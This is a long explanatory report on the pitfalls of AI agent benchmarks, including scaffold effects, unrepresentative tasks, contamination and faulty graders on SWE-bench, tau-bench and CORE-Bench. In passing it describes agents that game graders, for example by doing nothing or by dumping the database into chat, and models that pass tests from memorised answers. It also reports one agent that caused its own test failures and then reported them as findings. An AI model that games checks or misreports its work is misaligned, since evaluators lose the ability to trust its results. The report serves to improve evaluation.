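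One comparison shows how easily a single run could mislead a tester. In the first run, with a DeepSeek model on 445 other tasks, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. A tester who had seen only the second run would have reported that OpenCode was better. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

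Some effects held up, but only for particular combinations. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. Thirty-four of its trials ended this way, and all but one failed. With the DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

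With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and OpenCode differed more in cost than in success rate. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 with OpenCode, partly because Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while OpenCode sends 7,000.

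Two other comparisons of coding scaffolds found similar results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed token costs by a factor of 40 but the pass rate by at most 8 points. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a very simple scaffold was about as accurate as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 100 tasks, though the two products could easily cost twice as much.

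These results are consistent with HAL's finding that a specialised scaffold can beat a general one, because the later studies compared coding scaffolds that already work well. A poorly fitted scaffold can still greatly lower a score. Liu and Han cite a case in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### Failures with the same score

A success rate also treats every failure alike. In the airline tasks, an agent that refuses a valid cancellation scores 0, and so does one that cancels the wrong customer's trip. A customer who is refused can ask again, but one whose trip is cancelled by mistake may lose a seat.

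Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's logs for behaviour that the scores didn't distinguish, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some of the ordinary failures were actions that would have caused serious harm in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. They point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details while trying. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation in their airline trials. Severe violations were rare, especially among newer models, so they would barely affect an average.

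### What to report with a score

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for what was supposedly the same model on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, they knew the reports had used different scaffolds but still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older tests with fixed questions. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described each of five things: the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the papers on older tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers earned any credit for reporting the cost of running the agents, and none identified the exact software environment.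 AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20.

One person did the scoring, and some decisions were close. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well later papers report their results. It found omissions but no false statements, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the harness record these details automatically after every run, rather than relying on reviewers to notice what is missing.

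The same model name can refer to different versions at different times. OpenClaw reached the model GLM 5.1 through a service that passes requests on to other providers. The model scored 0.79 one afternoon and 0.33 within hours, after the service redirected the name to a different variant. Without the date and exact version, a reader could not explain the difference.

*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes publishing the trials themselves, along with the rules used to score them and a record of what was left out. Other researchers could then apply different rules to the same trials. Even a routine rule can change the result. In one of Liu and Han's runs, two of 45 trials were lost to technical faults, and the agent passed 19 of the rest. The pass rate is 44% if the lost trials are left out and 42% if they are counted as failures.

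A reader can interpret most scores with a few additional figures:

- the number of tasks and of trials at each task, with a margin of error calculated over tasks;
- pass^k if the agent has to succeed every time, or pass@k if a reliable check can pick out a good attempt, with the value of k;
- the average cost of a trial and the cost of each solved task;
- the exact versions of the model, scaffold and benchmark, the settings and the date;
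- the number of failures of each type, with harmful actions listed separately.

One score is enough for a quick choice between agents if they attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, the gap is well outside the margin of error, and the costs and consequences of failure are similar. A developer testing ten sets of instructions for an internal search tool can drop the worst ones based on success rate alone. An airline that wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision also needs to know how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, and what it does when it fails.

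## Do the test tasks resemble the work?

The margin of error on a score is calculated as if the test tasks were a random sample of the agent's work. Few test sets are random, because people write or choose the tasks. If an airline's real customers ask for different things than Emma Kim does, or ask in a different way, running more trials will narrow the margin without bringing the score closer to the agent's success rate with those customers.

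Test tasks are representative if they match the tasks the agent will meet in use. The kind of request has to match, and so do the difficulty and length of the tasks, how much the requests leave unclear, and how users behave. A test that matches in most of these ways can still mislead. NovelQA, which tests whether language models can answer questions about whole novels, gives the model all the questions about a book at once, whereas readers normally ask one at a time. *AI Agents That Matter* compared giving the model the entire book with searching the book and giving the model only the relevant passages. The two methods were about equally accurate. Searching cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions arrived one by one.

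User behaviour is probably the hardest part to copy. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the report of an October 2025 workshop with more than 40 experts, calls current simulations poor stand-ins for real people. A simulated customer may be more patient than a real one, which makes the agent look better. Tests can also make the agent look worse, because many give it no human help, while real users correct it as it works. *AI Agents That Matter* cites an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

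### How the mix of tasks changes a score

A shop's customer-service agent might succeed at 95% of look-ups, such as finding out when a parcel will arrive, but only 40% of refunds. If its developer tests it on 40 look-ups and 10 refunds, and it passes 38 of the look-ups and four of the refunds, it scores 84%. If half of live requests are for refunds, it will succeed only 67.5% of the time in use.

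The developer can correct for this by reweighting. For each kind of request, multiply the agent's success rate by that kind's share of live traffic, then add up the results:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%

The mix can also change which agent looks better:

| | Look-ups | Refunds | Score on the test set | Expected success in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current agent** | 95% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |
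| **Rival agent** | 85% | 70% | 82% | 77.5% |

Reweighting takes little work, since the developer only has to count the kinds of request in a sample of live conversations. But it makes the score depend heavily on the ten refund tasks, which roughly doubles the margin of error, from about 8 points to about 16. It also can't correct for requests that are missing from the test set, or for test refunds that are simpler than real ones.

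Something similar happened with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result in the first tests, in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), it beat human professionals on 48% of the tasks that called for slides, but on only 14% of the plain-text tasks. GPT-5 beat them on 22% of the plain-text tasks. A company that wanted an agent to write emails might have done better with GPT-5, although the gap could be partly luck, since the test may have included few plain-text tasks.

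### Tasks that are easy to grade

Testers tend to leave out work that is hard to score. This probably makes agents look better than they are, because tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result also tend to be the ones agents do best. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement or a sense of the house style.

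Selection can also make a test too hard. Mercor's APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, went through rounds of revision in which language models helped make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham (2026) say in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work.

### Tests in only one direction

Another common mistake is to test only the cases where an agent should act. Anthropic faced this problem when testing web search in its Claude chatbot. If every test question needs a search, such as one about the weather, a model that searches for everything can score well. The team added questions the model should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" It took many rounds of changes to both the instructions and the tests to get the balance right.

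Emma Kim's task has the same weakness if it is used alone. An agent that refuses every cancellation would pass it and any number of similar tasks. The set also needs tasks in which the customer is entitled to cancel.

An agent's score on a balanced test set can differ from its live performance, because real questions may not be evenly split. Suppose an agent searches in 98% of the cases where it should, and wrongly searches in 20% of the cases where it shouldn't. It scores 89% on a set split evenly between the two. If only a tenth of real questions need a search, it makes the right choice about 82% of the time. The even split is still useful for finding both missed and unnecessary searches, and the developer can estimate live performance by weighting the two results by how often each kind of question occurs in real use.

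### Tasks the agent has seen before

Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may include test tasks and their answers. This overlap is called contamination. When it happens, an agent may score well by remembering the answers, and a buyer may learn little from the score about how the agent will handle a new request.

Even without a leak, developers can cause a similar problem by adjusting an agent until it passes a particular set of tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* describes this as a more serious danger for agents than leaks, because many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks and a developer can write knowledge of them directly into the scaffold. In principle, an agent that only looks up stored answers could score 100%.

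The paper's main example is STeP, which in 2024 was the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites modeled on real ones. STeP scored 35.8%, more than 10 points above the next agent. It included hand-written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added a fixed ending to the web address, which works only until the site changes its addresses. This design was reasonable because STeP's developers wanted to build procedures for tasks known in advance. But a company choosing a web agent from the ranking could easily have misread the score.

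The usual protection is a held-out set, which is a group of tasks that developers can't see or use while they improve the agent. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones its developers worked with. It checked 17 agent benchmarks against this rule:

| What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks that held it out or planned to |
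|---|---|---|
| One task in fixed conditions, such as school arithmetic | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task in changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that gets a new layout | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Entire tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many fields | Entire fields | 0 of 2 |

The counts date from 2024, and the researchers sometimes had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be. The rule also applies to a company's private tests. If a team reads the logs of its held-out tasks and fixes the problems it finds, it has started tuning on those tasks and needs new ones.

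Using new tasks also reduces the risk that a model learned about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether its models could exploit software flaws. One version used only flaws from the previous three months for this reason.

### Tests that nearly every agent passes

Agents eventually score close to the maximum on most test sets. On SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full, a benchmark of software projects, Scale Labs lists the top three agents at 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1%, each with a margin of about half a percentage point. The gaps between them are smaller than that margin, so these scores don't show which agent is best. On the hard version of the benchmark, one of the three scores 98.0% and the other two score 92.2%, a difference that doesn't appear in the full set's results.

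A saturated test can make a real improvement look small. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested it on writing code in a single attempt, but the new model had improved on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent.

A test can be saturated, with good agents getting nearly everything right, and still represent the work. If most of a shop's customers ask simple questions, a representative test will be easy and a good agent should score close to full marks. The developer can keep that set to catch new faults, as Anthropic recommends, and write harder tasks to compare strong agents, but a score on the harder tasks doesn't estimate success with ordinary customers. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable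 chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the task makes the test better at separating models, but it also makes the average score lower than it would be over all the original tasks.

### Starting with 20 to 50 real failures

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, along with the checks they already make by hand before each release. Many teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks, but changes to an agent early in development often have large effects, so a small set is enough to detect them.

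This is good advice for catching regressions, which are faults that return after the team has fixed them. The tasks are realistic because each comes from something that went wrong for a real user. But a collection of failures doesn't represent the full range of users' requests, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of live requests. Its developer collects 40 failures and rewrites the instructions, and the new version passes 30 of them, for a test score of 75%. This score doesn't show whether the rewrite broke requests that used to succeed. If the 40 are typical failures and nothing else breaks, live success rises to 97.5%. If the rewrite also breaks a tenth of the requests that used to succeed, live success falls to 88.5%.

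Luck can also make the new version look better than it is. An unchanged agent with a 60% chance of success at every task will pass about 60% of its past failures on a second attempt. The developer should therefore rerun the old version on the same tasks before concluding that the new one is better.

To estimate a live success rate, a team needs a random sample of live requests, including those that went well. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a sample of 50 requests gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 requests reduce it to about 3. Someone also has to judge whether each request succeeded, so it is much easier to start with a set of known failures.

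### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two large benchmarks are meant to measure how well agents do paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), these professionals had an average of 14 years of experience. One task is to prepare a quote for a possible customer of a medical equipment company, using a price list and international health standards. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

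In GDPval, experts compare the agent's work with that of a human professional in their own occupation, without knowing which is which, and judge one better or the two equal. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons in the first tests. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

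The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 projects, of which 240 passed checks for completeness and quality. These include 3D models, architecture, animation and music. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client $633, though half took less than 12 hours and cost $200 or less. The organisers keep 230 of the projects private to limit contamination. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

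The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. In the latest scores from Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83%, a difference of about one project.

Some of the rise comes from better equipment. Brand and Burnham point out that early agents had an hour and often lacked relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer setup with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. With this setup, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Such large differences between models in similar setups suggest that better models also account for much of the progress.

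The same model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, though with different settings. Brand and Burnham suggested that the freelance projects were harder because they took people longer and because models were weaker with images, video and sound. Later results favour the second explanation, as the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but they can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. A tester therefore can't match test tasks to real work just by choosing tasks that take people the same amount of time.

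Both benchmarks cover less than their names suggest. In GDPval, the agent gets one complete set of instructions and must return finished work, while real clients change their minds and employees have to find out things they weren't told. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* says that GDPval's task descriptions are also unusually detailed, while the Remote Labor Index keeps the vague briefs of real clients. But the index leaves out jobs whose results take a long time to appear and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, so an airline choosing a customer-service agent would learn little from it.

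Researchers also disagree about which work a general benchmark should represent. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, because they expect most of the revenue from the most capable models to come from a few fields. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out. The benchmark is useful for following the most advanced models, but an insurer would need different tasks.

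An organisation can avoid this dispute by testing agents on its own work. Epoch AI did so with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. In October 2026, the best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer or rival models met the staff standard either, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

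### METR's trials with experienced developers

A realistic task still tests the agent without the people who would normally work with it. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 jobs on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which jobs they could use AI for.

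The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The models of the time did well on coding benchmarks, but a developer also had to write instructions, wait, check the result and bring it up to the project's standards, which code can fail to meet even when it passes unit tests. The trial was small, and the developers already knew their projects thoroughly, so AI had less to offer them than it might a newcomer.

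METR ran a larger follow-up with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new participants about 4% faster, but both margins of error included zero. METR thought these figures understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs that they didn't want to do without AI. The remaining jobs were probably those where AI helped least, so even a randomised trial on real work ended up with an unrepresentative set of tasks. The results are also too old to apply to the agents of late 2026.

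### What artificial tasks are good for

People who build simpler tests can reply that realism makes it harder to learn why an agent failed. A freelance animation project may go wrong because the agent misread the brief, couldn't operate the software or had poor taste. In tau2-bench's telephone tasks, a tester can add one fault at a time and see where the agent begins to struggle.

Artificial tasks also stay the same as time passes. Over half of the GDPval tasks involve research on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% ask about a period that was still in the future when the tasks were written, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025. An agent tested now can look up what happened. Trained experts have to score every project in the Remote Labor Index by hand, so nobody could run it after each change to an agent.

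This is a good argument for using artificial tasks to find out whether a change helped and which skill it affected, but not for using the score to predict how well the agent will do with real users. A developer who also wants that prediction can run a fixed set of artificial tasks after every change and test less often on recent requests from real users.

### Comparing test scores with live results

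Developers could measure how closely test tasks must resemble the work by comparing agents' test scores with the same agents' success rates in live use. Tabassi and colleagues call this predictive validity and list it among the subjects that still need research. *AI Agents That Matter* had proposed a version of it in 2024, in which the best agents on a simulated shopping benchmark would shop on Amazon.

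A company could do this with several versions of its own agent. It would test each version, then assign live requests to the versions at random. Human scorers would judge a random sample of each version's conversations without knowing which version produced them.

Suppose three versions of an agent score 70%, 80% and 90% on the test, and succeed with 60%, 66% and 72% of live requests. The test scores are higher than the live rates and further apart, but they put the versions in the right order, so the company can keep using the test to choose between them. If the live rates are instead 65%, 64% and 66%, the test measures something that hardly matters to customers. Three versions are too few to be confident of either conclusion, and the company would have to repeat the comparison as its agent and customers changed.

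Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed couldn't make this comparison, because they had no curated test set.

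## Do automatic checks record success correctly?

A company could copy its test tasks straight from live requests and still get a misleading score if its test records successes incorrectly. In many benchmarks, a code check decides which trials succeeded, and a harness runs the check, records the trials and adds up the results. The check and the harness are both software and can have bugs.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used benchmarks and reduced the problem to two questions. Does passing a task require the skill the task is meant to test? And does a pass mean that the agent completed the task?

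They expanded these questions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark builders and applied it to ten benchmarks. In seven of the ten, an agent could pass some tasks without the skill being tested, or could not pass them even with it. Seven also had graders whose results did not reliably match what the agent had done.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that sends empty replies and never uses a tool. It scored 38% on the airline tasks in the original tau-bench, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

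The do-nothing agent scores so well because 38% of the airline tasks are requests that an agent should refuse, like Emma Kim's, and doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state for those tasks. But the agent hasn't read the policy, looked up the booking or answered the customer. The same agent would gain very little in the shop tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible.

An agent that acts can fail by cancelling something when a task calls for no change, so not every agent's airline score is 38 points too high. But these tasks change what a middling score means. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 tasks, or 60%. If those include all 19 tasks that call for no change, it has passed only 11 of the other 31, or about 35% of the tasks where it has to do something.

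In a few tasks, the grader searches the agent's messages for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that copies the whole database into the chat will pass.

### Checks that cover too little

A check can also pass work that is wrong. In CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, one check looked for a certain command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running. Correcting this lowered scores by 32.5 percentage points. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers it fed to the code but not the shape of the data, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Agents also sometimes satisfy the scorer without doing the task.

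The most closely studied checks are in SWE-bench, the collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Its tasks are problems that people reported in open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. The agent receives the report and the unrepaired code, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs two groups of unit tests. Tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass.

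Programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, not to catch every incorrect one. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test uses data with missing values in both. One agent's patch passed this test but doesn't solve the problem, because it stops with an error when only x has a missing value.

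To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on the human fix and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed those tasks, and 92 of them were wrong.

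Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads the test results. It searches a log for the name of each test, and it often picked up the wrong text when an entry ran over two lines, which let more wrong patches pass. Across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite, they counted 345 wrong patches that had been scored as passing. Correcting these scores changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard, and the top two agents became tied.

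Newer coding agents can do this kind of audit. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), OpenAI's Codex received only a problem statement and one correct solution for each programming problem. Among 20,375 submissions, it found 589 buggy ones that the official tests had accepted. Five such tools together found 906, so any single audit probably misses many false passes.

### Patches that pass but that a project would reject

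Unit tests check whether code works, but a software project's members also need to be able to read and maintain it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by agents. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks from three projects.

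The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which patches came from people, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the unit-test score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

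How to interpret the gap depends on their reasons. Some patches left the reported fault in place or broke other code, so they are false passes by any standard. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and a developer who wants a quick repair for private use might count those as successes.

The result is good evidence that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's real problems. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work in response to comments. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the style faults. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the figure of one half may no longer hold.

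### Correct work that fails

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that reject correct work.

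In one task, the agent has to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails. In another task, the human-written fix dealt with three separate problems in a mathematics library. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

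About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no agent could pass them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best agents had already reached 80.9%. Faulty tasks could therefore account for most of those agents' remaining failures.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Every model it examined could reproduce some of the human fixes or details of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the setting appeared in the model's reasoning as a feature of a later version of the software. An agent can therefore pass a faulty test because the answer was in its training data, while a capable agent without that information fails.

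METR had found far fewer false fails. Its maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where false fails are likely to be more common, while METR's maintainers counted only patches that they would accept into the project. OpenAI's selection also makes false passes hard to find, because a model will usually pass a test that is too lenient, which keeps the task out of the sample.

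OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Within a day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task's tests wrongly required the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, because they came from an early version of the software in which "is not one of" did the same as "is one of".

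In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken. Teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name weak tests as the main fault, so the agents probably missed some false passes.

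Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI's audit also found both kinds of error. These audits cover the original SWE-Bench Pro, not the later V2.

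### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, changed even more. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Correcting the grader was one of two changes made between these scores, although people sometimes attribute the whole increase to it.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the HAL researchers who published the scores, separates the effects of the scaffold and the grading. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the researchers' own scaffold. It scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran it in Claude Code with the same grader, and 95% after corrections to the grading. The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 points of the rise and the grading for 17.

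The grading faults came from a sensible method of setting the range of accepted answers. HAL's researchers had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered "96.12" when the grader expected "96.124991…". Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and one was impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

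Nobody noticed the false fails while the best agents scored about 20%, because most trials failed for real reasons and few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. As agents improve, false fails make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so a tester who checked a grader with a weak agent needs to check it again with a strong one.

HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The other agents' scores come from the uncorrected grader, so they aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 95%.

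Anthropic also reports that METR found misconfigured tasks in its benchmark, which measures how long a job agents can complete. The instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. As a result, an agent that stopped at the stated score failed, while one that ignored the instructions and kept going could pass.

Some false fails appear only after a benchmark is released. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, uses live websites in its Chrome browser tasks. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline set.

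### Liu's audit of two leaderboards

A good task with a sound rule for success can still produce a wrong score if the harness applies the rule badly. HAL's developers built its shared harness partly to eliminate common bugs of this sort. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) reported an audit of HAL and tau2-bench. Liu ran no agents and used only the files both projects had published.

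**Ungraded trials.** HAL ran nine models on the original airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was made for the benchmark, and the Generalist, which was meant for any kind of task. On the 41 tasks whose solution involves reading or changing the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader would probably conclude that using a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy.

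The real cause was how its conversations ended. The tau-bench grader runs only after the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer outputs a closing marker. The Generalist usually sent a last message and stopped, and the simulated customer didn't normally reply with the marker. In those trials the grader never ran, and HAL recorded a score of 0. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of the Generalist's.

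Liu replayed the agents' actions from the missing trials in a copy of the airline database and applied the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap between the scaffolds disappeared. When compared model by model, the Generalist still trailed in seven of nine cases, but mostly by a few points, and there were too few trials to be sure that such small differences were real.

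Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only has to look something up. The rule passes any such trial that leaves the database unchanged, so these passes have the same weakness as the do-nothing agent's. The comparison between the two scaffolds is now fair, but 43% is not a reliable measure of either one's skill. The other tasks give stronger evidence of lost successes, because in all 23 of their ungraded trials that passed on replay, the agent had made the change the customer needed.

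HAL's harness sometimes counted the cost of a model call twice because it recorded the call at two levels of its software. Of 134 runs with usable logs, 70 showed exactly double the real cost and 46 showed the correct cost. For example, the leaderboard listed an airline run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99.

The doubling affected the costs of only some agents, so it could reverse a comparison between two agents with similar costs. It can't explain larger differences, such as that between the two web agents that cost $171 and $1,577 to test, because half of the larger figure is still more than four times the smaller.

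**The grader's actions in the agent's log.** The grader worked out the correct final database by carrying out the correct actions itself. Because it did this in the same software environment the agent had used, its actions were added to the agent's log. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet its log contained all the correct actions. A researcher using these records to study how agents behave would be studying some of the grader's actions as well as the agent's.

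**New grades for old trials.** When tau2-bench changes its grader, users can apply the new version to saved trials. Liu tested this on three sets of tasks:

- In banking, the maintainers had announced the change and corrected real errors, but it still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- In the airline set, they had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without warning that scores would no longer be comparable. Of 800 saved trials, 77 changed from pass to fail or the reverse, and models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points.
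- In the telephone set, the software misread four files from trials in which the agent worked without a customer. It rebuilt the test without the tools for operating the phone, so most of the recorded repairs had no effect. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual tool calls, then gave a final score as usual.

Liu reported the HAL errors to its maintainers on 3 September 2026. The maintainers replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three. They had already added notes to the leaderboard warning that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and that users should remove the grader's actions from the logs. But by early November they had not recalculated the costs, and the archived files were unchanged. Anyone who downloaded the files earlier, or copied a score into a paper, wouldn't see the notes. Liu had also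 received no reply by early November to the reports on the tau-bench and tau2-bench software.

The audit also contained an error, and Liu published a correction in November. The first version searched only the end of each record for the grader's actions, so it missed 73 Generalist trials that the grader had scored.

Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because most harnesses combine the same kinds of software components. That is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to tell how common the errors are. Liu also points out that none of the errors changes which generation of models appears stronger. They matter when a reader compares two scaffolds, two prices or two models with similar scores.

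### How to test a grader

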